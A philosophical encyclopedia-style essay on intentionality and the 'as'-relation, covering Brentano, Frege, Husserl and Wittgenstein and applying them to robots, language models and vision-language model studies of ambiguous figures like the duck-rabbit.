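# Intentionality and the "as"-relation: whether artificial systems can take something as something

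## What it means to take something as something

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief about Paris has it, and so do a fear of dogs, a memory of last summer and the sentence "Paris is in France". The term is technical and has little to do with acting on purpose. Intentions are only one of many kinds of state that have intentionality, alongside beliefs, hopes and regrets. Anyone who thinks about a thing thinks about it in some way, for instance as a city, as a former home or as a place to avoid, and many philosophers doubt that anyone could do otherwise. Thinking about a thing in some way is called taking something as something, or the "as"-relation.

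### Brentano's thesis

The modern discussion goes back to Franz Brentano, who in 1874 revived a medieval term to say what distinguishes the mind from the rest of nature. Judging and loving, for example, always have an object, and Brentano thought that no physical phenomenon has an object in this way. *Intentionality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides his position into three claims: mental states are directed at things other than themselves; those objects have what he called "intentional inexistence"; and all and only mental states have intentionality. The third claim is usually called Brentano's thesis.

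Brentano's term "inexistence" is misleading. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, reads it as existence *in* the mental act, in the way that an act of hearing contains the sound heard, and not as a failure to exist. Brentano did later worry about objects that fail to exist, but mainly in an appendix of 1911. Cleopatra could have kissed Caesar only if he existed, but a reader can love Anna Karenina even though she does not exist. Because the thinker has to exist and the object does not have to, Brentano suggested that thinking of something may be only "quasi-relational", meaning that it resembles a relation without quite being one.

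Crane reports that most philosophers today reject Brentano's thesis, and they raise two objections. The first is that some mental states, such as pains and undirected anxiety, seem to be about nothing. Crane thinks these cases fail, since a pain in the ankle presents the ankle as hurting. The second is that a primitive intentionality exists outside the mind, for example in a plant's disposition to move towards the light. This objection matters for machines because, if Brentano was right, any machine with intentionality would have a mind. If plants have a little intentionality, a machine could have some too, but we could conclude much less about whether it has a mind.

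### One object under several aspects

Two thoughts can be about the same object and still be different thoughts. In *On Sense and Reference* (1892), Gottlob Frege used the example of the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. A rational person can believe at dusk that the evening star is shining without believing that the morning star is shining, because she thinks the morning star is a different planet. She would learn something if told that the evening star is the morning star, whereas everyone already knows that the evening star is the evening star.

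Frege's solution was to distinguish a name's reference, the object it stands for, from its sense, which contains the "mode of presentation", the way the name presents that object. In his geometrical example, three lines *a*, *b* and *c* cross at a single point, so "the intersection of *a* and *b*" and "the intersection of *b* and *c*" have the same reference but different senses. Sense is close to what we may call the aspect, which is what a taker takes the object as. But Frege's senses are abstract, and any number of people can grasp the same one. His account leaves open what it is for somebody, or something, to grasp a sense.

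What a person wants can depend on the aspect under which they think of it, as the story of Oedipus shows. He married Jocasta, and Jocasta was his mother, so it follows that he married his mother. He also *wanted* to marry Jocasta, but it does not follow that he wanted to marry his mother, and he would have denied it. The substitution test checks whether a true report can become false when a name in it is replaced with another name for the same thing. Reports of kicking, kissing and marrying stay true. Reports of believing and wanting often do not, because they convey how the person conceives of the object as well as which object it is. Logicians call a sentence that fails the test "intensional", with an *s*, a term students often confuse with "intentional".

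The test picks out an aspect only in *de dicto* reports. Smith (2012), answering a question on the website AskPhilosophers about whether Oedipus intended to kill his father, traces the puzzle to the distinction between *de re* and *de dicto*. On the *de re* reading, we report that Oedipus intended to kill a certain man, who was in fact his father. This is true whatever we call the man. On the *de dicto* reading, we report the intention as Oedipus would have framed it, so the words "his father" make the report false.

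Roderick Chisholm proposed in 1957 to use features of this kind as a criterion for intentionality in general, but the criterion faces two kinds of counterexample. Some reports of seeing stay true when one name is replaced by another for the same person. Romain Gary also wrote as Ajar, so anyone who saw Gary saw Ajar, whether or not she knew it. Substitution can also fail in descriptions of things that don't think. A compass indicates the North Pole, and polar bears live there, but the compass does not indicate where the polar bears live, because no law of nature puts them there. The description of the compass is therefore intensional, yet we would hardly credit the compass with thoughts about the Pole.

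Instruments still differ from thinkers, who can distinguish between conditions that a law of nature links. If a law connects electric current with voltage, a galvanometer that indicates one automatically indicates the other. But a student can know that a current is flowing and have no idea that there is a voltage difference. A description of a robot may fail the substitution test, but this would show little about the robot, since descriptions of compasses fail it too. The question is whether the finer distinctions make any difference to the robot itself.

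John Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), calls this feature "aspectual shape", a term still in use. To see a car is to see it from a certain point of view and as having a certain colour and form. A man may want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, even though the glass is the same. Searle adds that the aspectual shape must matter to the agent. The difference between the two desires depends on the drinker's own point of view, so an observer does not give the drinker more desires by describing the liquid in other ways.

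Crane treats aspectual shape as one of two marks of intentionality, the other being directedness, the apparent relation to an object. Philosophers dispute whether these marks belong only to minds. A fragile glass has a disposition to break even if it never breaks, which can look like directedness at something that does not exist. Voltolini (2020), in *Why the Mark of the Dispositional*, discusses an objection by Nes that uses dispositions as a counterexample to the two marks. Crane had answered by requiring representation as well. Voltolini thinks that this answer fails and that Crane never needed it, provided we understand both marks in terms of how things appear to a subject. Searle's demand that the aspect matter to the agent also favors this reading. But the reading rules out from the start any machine to which nothing appears, so someone who thinks machines can take things as something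 will want an argument for accepting it.

### The parts of the relation

It helps to take the relation to pieces. Five parts will do, and Oedipus supplies an example of each.

| Part | What it is | Oedipus and Jocasta |
|---|---|---|
| Taker | Whatever does the taking, be it a person, an animal or a machine | Oedipus |
| Object | What the taker takes | The woman herself |
| Aspect | What the taker takes it as | A widow he is free to marry |
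| Standard | What makes the taking right or wrong | Whether he is in fact free to marry her; he is not |
| Difference | What the taker does next because of the taking | He marries her |

The later sections discuss which of these parts an artificial system can supply on its own and which it has only because people supply them.

A standard of correctness makes it possible to misrepresent an object, that is, to take it as something it is not. Smoke carries information about fire, but it cannot be mistaken about fire in the way Oedipus was mistaken about Jocasta. When a taking doesn't match the world, the mistake can be in the taking or in what the person does. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a customer who shops from a list and a detective who watches him and lists what he buys. If the customer's list doesn't match his basket, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if the detective's list doesn't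 match it, the detective has made a mistake in his writing. Intentions are like the customer's list, and beliefs are like the detective's. When a person steps on a chair and it collapses, the fault may lie in her belief that the chair was sound. If the chair was sound and she missed her footing, her belief was correct and the mistake was in her action.

An observer can most easily check how taking something as something affects behaviour, but Searle denies that behaviour settles the aspect under which the thing is taken. Any behaviour that seeks water also seeks H₂O. He imagines a "zombie", a being without consciousness, built to look for water. It might say that it wants water and not H₂O, but we would then have to ask what it means by those words, and any further words would raise the same question. Searle concludes that there is no fact about which aspect the zombie's search involves,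 and hence that the search has no intentionality.

Searle's example of water and H₂O is extreme, though. Nothing is water without being H₂O, so no situation could distinguish a search for one from a search for the other. Many other aspects can be distinguished in practice. A chair with a broken backrest is no good to someone who wants to lean back but fine for someone who wants to stand on it, so the two people will choose differently. Behaviour can therefore narrow down the aspect considerably, even if Searle is right that it never narrows it to one. It would still be hard to tell by watching someone whether they took an object as a step or as a firm, flat thing of climbable height.

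### A robot climbs on a chair

Suppose a household robot has to fetch a jar from a shelf it can't reach. It pushes a chair up to the shelf, climbs on the seat and grabs the jar. Does the robot take the chair as a step?

Nothing in the story is far beyond existing machines. In *MotionDisco* (2026), a real humanoid robot climbs onto a table while moving a box, using its hands on the table for support. In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026), a robot uses boxes and crates as platforms to retrieve an object from a high shelf.

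The method begins with an object that the robot can already use for the task. A model trained on images and text proposes features of that object that might determine whether the attempt succeeds. A program then produces altered versions of the object, longer or heavier or more sharply angled, and the robot tests them in a physics simulation. A feature counts as causally relevant if changing it changes the outcome, and the simulation also gives the range of values within which the task succeeds. To judge a new object, the system reshapes its model of the old one until the two match as closely as possible, then checks whether the resulting values fall inside that range. If the real attempt still fails, the system looks for features it may have missed, then moves on to the next candidate.

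Which features of an object matter depends on the task. The angled head of a hockey stick matters for pulling something closer, as Akbulut and colleagues note, but not for using the stick as a paperweight. *Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier system that used a language model (a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to answer and act) and pulled a milk carton within reach using a hammer as an L-shaped handle. In *Put the Bear on the Chair!*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2021) built a robot that seats a teddy bear on unfamiliar chairs. The robot works out the bear's pose by simulating a virtual figure sitting down, and it succeeded at a very high rate on 12 new chairs. A chair could thus count as a seat for one machine and as a step for another, and the difference would show in what each machine tests for.

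That sounds like taking-as. But the phrase can cover at least four things, which writers on the subject often run together.

The weakest sense of taking something as something is responding differently to it. A thermostat responds to cold, a plant responds to light, and a robot with a bumper stops when it touches a chair. The robot would stop the same way at a wall, so its response does not involve taking the chair as a step or as furniture.

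To treat a thing as F, where F is any kind or role, is to deal with it in a way that suits Fs and to change course when it lacks a feature that matters to being F. A robot that climbs on whatever is under a shelf, even wet cardboard, does not treat a chair there as a step in this sense. A robot that tests the seat for firmness and rejects chairs on castors much more plausibly does. People often treat chairs as steps without believing that a chair is a step.

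Seeing a thing as F concerns how the thing looks to the viewer. Someone can see a thing that is F without seeing it as F. The admirer who saw Ajar without recognising him did not see him as Ajar. Seeing a thing as F also differs from believing that it is F. A straight stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, so she sees it as bent without believing that it is bent. Whether anything looks any way to a robot is a much harder question than whether the robot rejects chairs on castors.

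Judging that a thing is F means committing oneself to a claim, which can be false and can count for or against other claims. The household robot might display the words "this chair will serve as a step" without holding them true. We would have reason to doubt that it held them true if it then climbed another chair that it had just described as broken.

A robot could treat a chair as a step without showing any sign of seeing it as a step or judging it to be one. Whether the robot takes the chair as a step may therefore depend on whether "take" means treat, see or judge.

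### Original, derived and as-if intentionality

Even when a machine seems to take something as something, we can ask where its intentionality comes from. Searle uses three sentences about thirst to distinguish three cases. "I am thirsty" ascribes a real state to the speaker, a feeling that involves a desire to drink. "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech, since the lawn only behaves as if it wanted water. "*J'ai grand soif*" does mean that the speaker is very thirsty, but it gets that meaning from French speakers, and the same sounds might have meant something else or nothing.

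The speaker's thirst has original intentionality (Searle prefers "intrinsic"), meaning that its aboutness does not depend on anyone else's interpretation. The French sentence has derived intentionality, as maps and road signs do. The lawn has only as-if intentionality, which Searle insists is not a kind of intentionality at all. He classes thermostats and computers with the lawn whenever we speak of what they perceive or know. His Chinese room, in which a man follows rules for symbols he cannot read, is part of the same line of argument.

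His argument for distinguishing real from as-if intentionality is a reduction to absurdity. A falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and were following a rule to get there. If behaving as if one had a goal were enough, everything in the universe would have a mind. This is a good argument against anyone who counts every regularity as intentionality. It is weaker against someone who also requires a standard of correctness, because a stone cannot fall incorrectly, while the robot on the chair can certainly get something wrong. We may still have to ask whose standard the robot violates when it does.

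Other philosophers reject parts of the scheme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality, and Fred Dretske held that any device that carries information has some degree of intentionality. On Dretske's view, the robot would already have a little genuine intentionality, and the question would be how much more it needs.

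The robot gives us material for all three headings. If an engineer has stored the label "step" in its memory, the label is about steps in the way a road sign is about a bend. If the owner says that the robot wants the jar, Searle would call this a harmless metaphor. The robot's own handling of the chair is harder to classify. People described the task and decided what would count as success, as they did for the robot with the crates, and that is a reason to call the robot's intentionality derived. But they did not decide whether this particular chair would bear the robot's weight. The robot had to find that out from the chair, and if it has any original intentionality, it is most likely to be found here.

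There are three broad views on whether machines can take something as something. The first is that they can, because the right organisation, history or dealings with the world would supply every part of the relation. The second is that they cannot, because the aspect or the standard always comes from the people who build and interpret the machine, or because a machine would have to be conscious or alive to do so. The third is that it depends on the kind of taking. For example, a robot might really treat a chair as a step without seeing it as one or judging that it will serve as one.

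## Husserl on perceiving something as something

Edmund Husserl, a student of Brentano, founded phenomenology, the study of experience from the point of view of the person who has it. His *Logical Investigations* (1900–01) includes a detailed account of how we perceive something as something. Unlike Brentano, he denied that the object of an experience is inside the experience. He called any experience with intentionality an "act", even if it involves no activity, so seeing a tree and wishing for rain are both acts.

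### Sensation, interpretation and object

When a person turns a box around in her hands, the colours and shapes she senses change, yet she sees the same box throughout. Husserl concludes that the box she sees cannot be the same thing as her sensations. On his model, her sensations supply a content, an apprehension (*Auffassung*) interprets this content in a certain sense, and a box appears to her.

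The interpretation can also change while the content stays the same. Someone may enjoy a pattern of arabesques as decoration and suddenly realise that it is probably writing. Husserl attributes the difference to the apprehension, which he describes as "ensouling" the sensations.

According to Husserl, a perceiver who sees a box lives through her sensations and her apprehension of them, but the object that appears to her is the box. Neither the sensations nor the apprehension appears to her as an object, so in perceiving something as a box she does not first inspect raw data and then label them.

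In one of Husserl's examples, a visitor to a waxworks sees a charming woman beckoning to him on the stairs, but she turns out to be a wax figure. Until he notices, he sees a woman, and his perception is as good as any other. Afterwards he sees a figure that represents a woman, though unlike the museum's Napoleon and Bismarck, it is not a likeness of a particular person. Husserl says that the two perceptual interpretations overlap and conflict. The visitor can attend to the woman or to the wax figure, but he cannot take both to be real. The object was wax all along, so he misrepresented it when he took it as a woman.

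### Matter and quality

Husserl distinguishes the quality of every act from its matter. The quality is the kind of act it is, such as judging, asking or wishing. The matter determines which object the act is about and what the person takes that object as. If one person asserts that there are intelligent beings on Mars, another asks whether there are, and a third wishes that there were, their acts have the same matter but different qualities.

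An act's matter determines both which object the act is about and how it presents that object. "The victor at Jena" and "the vanquished at Waterloo" both name Napoleon but differ in meaning. Husserl illustrates the same point about matter with "the equilateral triangle" and "the equiangular triangle", which present one figure in two ways. This is close to Frege's distinction between sense and reference, but Husserl also tries to explain what it is to grasp a sense. On his account, a person grasps a sense by performing an act of a certain type, and two people grasp the same sense when their acts are of the same type.

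Husserl adds that acts with different matters can be about the same object, but acts with the same matter cannot be about different objects. The second half is doubtful, since he himself says that "a horse" keeps its meaning whether we apply it to Alexander's horse Bucephalus or to a cart-horse. Similarly, two indistinguishable chairs might put a robot into the same internal state. If that state is the robot's counterpart of matter, something else must determine which chair the robot is dealing with, presumably the fact that one of them is in front of its camera.

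The distinction also explains what changes when the visitor discovers that the woman on the stairs is a wax figure. The same woman still appears to him with the same features, but he no longer takes her to be real. The appearance has kept its matter and changed its quality. Husserl used the case against the view that every perception consists of a neutral presentation with an added belief. The appearance that remains after the discovery conflicts with the visitor's perception of the wax figure, and Husserl could find no such conflicting appearance in the original perception.

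A machine that attaches a confidence score to the label "woman" fits the account of perception that Husserl rejected. When the score drops, the machine replaces the label, whereas Husserl's visitor to the waxworks still sees a woman even though he knows she is wax.

### Expecting more than one sees

A person can think about a chair in the next room without seeing it. Husserl calls this an empty intention. If she walks in and finds the chair as she had thought of it, her perception fulfils the intention. He compares the intention to aiming and its fulfilment to hitting. The chair has to appear to her as the thing she meant, in the way she meant it, so merely having some sensation is not enough for fulfilment.

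Ordinary perception is partly empty as well. Someone looking at a chair sees the front but takes it to have a back and an underside. Husserl later called this range of expected further views the "horizon". To take the chair as a step is to expect, among other things, that the seat will be firm. If the seat sags, it disappoints that expectation, and she may stop taking the chair as a step.

Such expectations are seldom explicit thoughts. *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference* (2022) describes how Husserl builds them into every moment of experience. Someone listening to a melody hears the present note ("primal impression"), keeps hold of the notes just past ("retention") and has a sense of what will come next ("protention"). The next note may fulfil or frustrate the protention, and the listener need not pay attention to any of this.

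Anticipation lets the taker find out that it was wrong without an observer pointing it out. But the taker can be wrong without being disappointed. A visitor who walks past the wax woman is mistaken about her even if he never finds out. We could say that he *would* have been disappointed had he touched her hand, but then we need to specify which possible disappointments count.

### Doubts about raw sensation

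Critics object that nobody ever has an uninterpreted sensation. Aron Gurwitsch, who combined Husserl's ideas with Gestalt psychology, argued that what we sense is organised from the start. A note sounds different in a melody than it does alone, so we cannot assume that the sensation is the same in both cases. Ambiguous figures such as the duck-rabbit raise the same difficulty. Husserl can reply that he never claimed we encounter sensations before objects. But he still has little evidence that seeing the woman and seeing the wax figure share a sensory content, since no one can examine that content without interpreting it one way or the other.

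Husserl came to doubt the scheme, partly because of his work on time. If hearing a note as just past meant interpreting a content, the content would have to be present now, and it is hard to see how interpreting something present could make us aware of the past. De Palma argues in *Das Schema Inhalt-Auffassung in Husserls Denken* that Husserl tried many times to overcome the scheme altogether. De Palma thinks that applying it to perception contradicts Husserl's own criticism of the theory that we perceive things through images. He also finds in Husserl the view that sensory contents have a lawful structure before anyone apprehends them. If so, interpretation works on material that is already ordered, and what we take a thing as depends at least partly on that order.

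### The noema, and Dreyfus's comparison with frames

Husserl (1913), in *Ideen zu einer reinen Phänomenologie und phänomenologischen Philosophie*, used the term "noema" for what a mental act is directed at, taken exactly as the act presents it. The noema of seeing a tree is the tree as perceived. Husserl remarks that this noema, unlike the tree itself, cannot burn down.

Interpreters disagree about what the noema is. Dagfinn Føllesdal argued in 1969 that it is an abstract sense, similar to Frege's but extended from language to all acts. We see the tree *through* this sense and do not see the sense itself. Robert Sokolowski and John Drummond reply that the noema is the tree itself, considered in reflection as it appears. They think Føllesdal puts an intermediary between the perceiver and the world. His reading explains the waxworks case more easily, because a sense can exist when no woman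 does, whereas his opponents have to explain what the "woman as she appears" is. The dispute also matters for machines, because on Føllesdal's reading an engineer might hope to build something that carries a sense, but on his opponents' reading no inner structure could be a noema, and an object would have to appear to someone.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of artificial intelligence, extended Føllesdal's reading. In *Husserl, Intentionality, and Cognitive Science* (1982), a collection he edited, he presented the noema as a hierarchy of rules for what to expect of an object. He thought Husserl had anticipated the "frames" that Marvin Minsky proposed in the 1970s. A frame is a data structure for a typical object or situation. A frame for a living room has slots for walls, windows and furniture, and each slot holds a default value until observation replaces it. If there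 are too many mismatches, the program tries another frame. Dreyfus thought both projects failed because they could not account for what is relevant in a situation.

Several philosophers replied that Dreyfus had misread Husserl. Ronald McIntyre accepted that the noema is a sense but pointed out that a computer processes symbols by their form alone, and Husserl never tried to explain intentionality by formal rules. Anyone who sides with Sokolowski and Drummond will reject Dreyfus's comparison, because for them the noema is not a representation in the head. Protentions are also a problem for Dreyfus, because the contents of Minsky's slots are explicit representations and protentions, as *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference* notes, are not. This last objection counts against frames but much less against modern neural networks, which learn expectations from examples without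 anyone writing them down.

### Testing the model on a predictive network

A network might receive a video of a chair one frame at a time and predict each next frame. In training, an algorithm compares each prediction with the actual frame and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

Much of Husserl's model has a counterpart in this network. The pixel values change as the camera moves, like the sensations of the person turning the box. They put the network into an internal state, which plays roughly the role of apprehension. If the network stores information about earlier frames, the same frame can produce different states depending on what came before. The prediction corresponds to anticipation, and a large error corresponds to frustration. *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference* draws similar parallels with active inference, the theory that organisms constantly predict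 their sensory input and act to make it match their predictions. But the paper only compares two theories, and it lists several candidates for retention and protention, leaving the choice between them to further work.

Fulfilment is harder to match. A network might predict pixels with little error by continuing patterns of movement, without treating the views as views of one chair. We can test for the difference. A network that treats the chair as one lasting thing should predict that it will reappear after someone walks in front of it. If the seat buckles like cardboard under a hand, the network should also change its predictions about what will happen when a person steps on it.

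The network has no obvious counterpart of quality either, since it produces only predictions and has no separate way of asking or wishing. A robot that plans comes a little closer to having one. The robot that used crates as platforms ran simulations before it acted, so it could use the same description to suppose something and to report what was there.

Finally, Husserl's acts are experiences, and nothing in this comparison shows that the network has any. He insisted that we find differences in apprehension by describing experience, and he set aside hidden processes in the unconscious or the nervous system. He would presumably set aside a network's internal states for the same reason. For anyone who holds that consciousness is the source of content, this is enough to decide the question against the network. The lack of a self, however, is no obstacle on Husserl's early view, because in the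 *Logical Investigations* he denied that reference to an "I" is an essential part of an act.

### Do language models mean anything?

A language model predicts words, and only words confirm or disappoint its predictions. Given "the back of the chair is", it may predict "brown", and "brown" may come next, but the model never sees the back of the chair. When the model writes, it supplies the next word itself and adds it to its input. In Husserl's terms, any intention it had towards chairs would stay empty. This applies less to a model that controls a robot with a camera, because the model receives results it did not write.

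An empty intention is still an intention. Husserl held that a statement has its meaning whether or not anyone can ever confirm it, so a model's lack of perception does not by itself show that its words mean nothing. A Husserlian who denies that language models mean anything has to argue that no meaning-giving act lies behind the words. One such argument is that people first formed the relevant meanings in perception and in dealing with each other, and that the model reproduces the patterns these left in text, which would make its meanings derived. Even if the patterns did originate this way, the argument needs a further premise to rule out that a system trained on them could come to mean something itself, since children also get most of their words from other people.

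In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) argue that "models can mean". They propose asking whether a model has relations between signs and objects, rather than whether it has mental states. They compare these relations with Husserl's structure of act and noema, matching their "concepts" to acts and their "signs" to the terms that stand for objects. But they deny that language models are *intentional* meaning-agents. They say that an intentional act grasps its object as one coherent thing, whereas a model holds many conflicting meanings at once and has no environment of its own to give some of them priority.

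Pock and colleagues' theory makes it easy for a model to have meaning, because it treats the input text as the sign and the next piece of text as the object the sign picks out. For Husserl, the object of "the victor at Jena" is Napoleon, not another string of words. They also respond to the objection that we merely ascribe meaning to models, pointing out that we ascribe it to other people too. But people who hold that human intentionality is original do not think that other people's meanings come from our ascribing them.

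Byrne's *The Phenomenology of ChatGPT* uses Husserl to study the reader instead of the machine. In manuscripts of 1913–14, Husserl argued that we experience words as coming from someone who wants to communicate with us. We see smoke and then think of fire, but when we read words we think directly of what they are about, without choosing to. Byrne thinks this creates a conflict for someone reading a chatbot's text, who knows that no one is communicating with her but passively experiences the words as another person's. She is like the visitor who knows that the woman on the stairs is wax and still sees her beckoning. Byrne assumes that no one is behind the text. But if he is right about how we read, the words would seem to come from someone whether or not anyone was there, so this impression is not evidence that the model means anything.

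## Seeing an ambiguous figure as one thing or another

Husserl's visitor was mistaken about the woman on the stairs, but viewers can take some pictures in either of two ways without making a mistake. The best-known example is the duck-rabbit, a drawing of a head whose two long projections can be seen as a duck's bill or a rabbit's ears. It appeared in a German magazine in 1892, and Ludwig Wittgenstein made it famous among philosophers by discussing it in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953).

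### The drawing stays the same

Suppose someone has only seen a duck in the drawing and then suddenly sees a rabbit. She knows no line has moved, and if she copied the drawing before and after seeing the rabbit, her two copies would match. Yet she wants to say she sees it differently now. Wittgenstein calls this experience "noticing an aspect".

Wittgenstein resists the idea that a private picture in her mind has changed, since she would draw the same lines again if she tried to show it to us. He also resists the idea that she sees what she saw before and merely interprets it differently. To interpret something, he says, is to form a hypothesis that may prove false, and someone who exclaims "Now it's a rabbit!" is not guessing about the drawing. This raises some difficulty for Husserl, who explained the change from arabesques to writing as a new interpretation of the same sensations, though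 he did not think of apprehension as guesswork either.

Wittgenstein remarks, without offering a theory of his own, that noticing an aspect seems half visual experience and half thought, and that it depends partly on the will. It makes sense to ask someone to see the figure as a rabbit now, but not to see a red leaf green.

He also distinguishes noticing an aspect from seeing it continuously. A person who has only ever seen a rabbit in the drawing will say "It's a rabbit", just as she might say "It's a red circle". She won't say "I'm seeing it as a rabbit", because she doesn't know there is another way to see it. Only someone who knows that the drawing can also be seen as a duck can say that she is seeing it as a rabbit.

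### Blindness to aspects and to meanings

Wittgenstein asks whether there could be people who were unable to see something as something, and he calls them "aspect-blind". Their eyesight would be normal, and they could recognise a line drawing of a cube as a drawing of a cube and perhaps build a box from it, but the cube would never flip from one orientation to the other as it does for us. He thinks they would have a different relationship to pictures, and he compares their condition to lacking a musical ear.

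Wittgenstein thought aspect-blindness important because of a parallel with words. Most English speakers can say "till" by itself and mean it as a verb, and if they repeat it ten times it starts to sound like noise. In notes from the late 1940s, he imagined a "meaning-blind" person who has no such experiences. She could still use the word correctly, both in "till a field" and in "wait till six o'clock". Wittgenstein suspected that she would not lose much, because he thought the meaning of a word depends on how people use it and not on what they experience when they say it. A meaning-blind person in his sense can therefore still understand language.

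### Whether we see forks as forks

If all perception involves taking something as something, then a diner sees her fork as a fork. Wittgenstein thought it would make no sense for her to say "Now I'm seeing this as a fork", and that we would not understand her if she did. He adds that people do not "take" the cutlery at a meal for cutlery.

Stephen Mulhall nevertheless argued in *On Being in the World* (1990) that Wittgenstein's main interest was in the continuous seeing of aspects, and that such seeing runs through ordinary life. When we look at a photograph of a friend, we say that he is smiling. We do not first notice patches of grey and then work out that they depict a man, as an aspect-blind person might have to. For Mulhall, continuous aspect perception shows in this readiness to describe and respond to a thing as the kind of thing it is. He finds the same readiness in how we deal with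 words, people and tools. He can accept Wittgenstein's remark about cutlery because it concerns what the diner can say about herself, and Wittgenstein does let an onlooker say that someone is seeing the duck-rabbit as a rabbit even if she would never say so herself.

Avner Baz objected in *What's the Point of Seeing Aspects?* (2000) that Mulhall had turned a particular kind of experience into a general condition of perception. An aspect strikes us and then fades when our attention moves on, and we usually mention it to get somebody else to see it. We say that a baby looks like its grandfather in the hope that others will see the likeness, but nobody needs help to see that a fork looks like a fork. According to Baz, Mulhall's readiness is just ordinary familiarity with things, and Wittgenstein's remarks about continuous seeing concern a few special cases, such as the person who only knows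 the rabbit.

Baz is right that the words "seeing as" add nothing when no alternative is in view. But the readiness Mulhall describes is real whatever we call it, and a machine might have it or lack it. The remark about cutlery also doesn't apply to the household robot's chair, because treating a chair as a step contrasts obviously with its normal use for sitting.

### How to tell more than labelling

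A program that answers "duck" whenever it receives the duck-rabbit has attached a label to it. Its answer matches that of a person who has only ever seen the duck, but so would the answer of a program that said "duck" to everything. A machine would have to do four further things before we could say that it was doing more than labelling:

- give both readings of the figure
- switch from one to the other on request
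- say what in the figure supports each reading, for example that the duck's bill is the rabbit's ears
- report no ambiguity in a figure that has none, such as a plain duck.

These abilities would show that the machine relates each reading to the figure, but not that it sees aspects in Wittgenstein's sense. An aspect-blind person could learn that the drawing can stand for either animal, point to the ears and the bill, and answer "rabbit" when asked for the rabbit, without the figure ever looking different to him.

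A machine can also pass most of the test from memory. The duck-rabbit has been in books for over a century, usually with a caption that gives both readings, so a model trained on text and images from the internet may have learned the caption along with the figure. Such a model could name both animals and explain that the duck's bill doubles as the rabbit's ears without relying on the picture. Researchers can guard against this by using new figures and including unambiguous pictures that resemble the famous ones.

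### The tests of 2024

The first large study, *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024), tested twelve models from six families. Vision-language models take both images and text as input. The researchers collected 29 "bistable" images, each with two readings that viewers cannot see at the same time, and applied 116 changes of brightness, tint and rotation. In one task they measured the probability each model assigned to the two labels, and in another they asked the models that generate text to describe the image.

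Most models strongly favoured one reading, and every model that described the duck-rabbit in its own words described a duck. Changes in brightness and tint barely affected the probabilities. Even at full strength, when they made the image monochrome, these changes left most models' preferences much the same, which suggests that the preferences depended little on the picture. Rotation had a larger effect. Using seven different prompts made little difference on average across all twelve models. Panagopoulou and colleagues conclude that the wording of the prompt mattered most, but this holds only for some models. Some models that had learned from the same images and captions but contained different language models had nearly opposite preferences, which is stronger evidence for the influence of language.

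Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested whether models report an illusion where there is none. He took ten well-known illusions, including the duck-rabbit, and made a look-alike of each that contained no illusion. He replaced the duck-rabbit with an ordinary duck, and two equal lines that look unequal with lines of obviously different lengths. He also made simpler control images. Of the eight models he tested, the three leading ones, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, treated most of the look-alikes as illusions. When he began the question with "In the following visual illusion", they treated all or nearly all of the look-alikes that way. They also reported illusions in some of the controls.

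These models failed the requirement about plain figures, which also casts doubt on their correct answers to the real illusions. Ullman thinks they were probably matching the image to similar ones from their training. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) compared genuine illusions with fake ones of similar shape in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, and they also suspected that the models' answers came from prior knowledge of illusions.

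### New figures and a look inside the model

The best evidence on ambiguous figures comes from Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*. Besides the duck-rabbit, they used 50 newly generated pictures, each designed to look like a different animal after a quarter turn. Their controls were pictures of a duck alone, a rabbit alone, and a duck and a rabbit side by side. They studied five models of the LLaVA family in detail and ran shorter checks on four others.

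The models' answers depended on the figure in ways that memory would not easily explain. When Takatsuki and colleagues rotated the 50 new pictures one degree at a time, the animal a model favoured changed at a particular angle in 37 to 44 of them, depending on the model. In the duck-rabbit, a red circle near the duck's beak made "duck" more likely, and one near the rabbit's mouth made "rabbit" more likely. People tend to look at similar places when they report each animal.

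Hints in the prompt also worked. Both "It starts with 'r'" and "It's Easter" favoured the rabbit, and the Easter hint has a similar effect on people. But the same hints hardly ever produced a rabbit when the picture showed only a duck. They therefore helped to choose between readings that the picture allowed, which comes close to switching on request without reporting an ambiguity that isn't there.

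The models seldom gave both readings. Even near the angle where a new picture switched from one animal to the other, the main model gave only about 10% of its probability to answers that named more than one animal. When the duck and rabbit were side by side, it gave such answers at least 98%, so it could list two animals when there were two. All five LLaVA models also counted one object in the ambiguous pictures and two in the side-by-side ones. The single answers should not count against the models, since people also usually report one animal at a time. A hint that there were two animals made some models more likely to name both.

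Nobody asked these models which parts of the figure supported each reading, but the researchers could look for those parts themselves. A vision-language model divides an image into patches and represents each patch by a vector, a list of numbers. In the main model, some patches of the duck-rabbit carried information associated with "bird" and others with "rabbit". When the researchers set the vectors of the patches associated with one animal to zero, the probability that the model would name that animal fell almost to nothing. The model's answer depended on the parts of the drawing that support it, but this does not mean that it could point them out.

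Takatsuki and colleagues found that the hints worked differently, mostly through the processing of the text. A hint that made the model look for a rabbit in the drawing should have changed which patches the text drew on, but this route accounted for only about 3% of the effect. When a person sees the rabbit on request, the drawing itself looks different to her, whereas the hint seems mostly to have changed which word the model was likely to produce.

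*Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (Agate, 2026) also traces the choice of reading to the language side. Agate collected 3,320 captions for 83 images from a single model, LLaVA-1.6-7B. For ten images, at least 95% of the captions gave neither reading when the prompt was neutral, but the model chose one for all ten when asked "Is this an X or a Y?" Agate presents this contrast as a measurable version of Wittgenstein's distinction between seeing and seeing-as. But a model allowed only two answers will choose one whether or not the picture supports it, as the 2024 results with monochrome images suggest.

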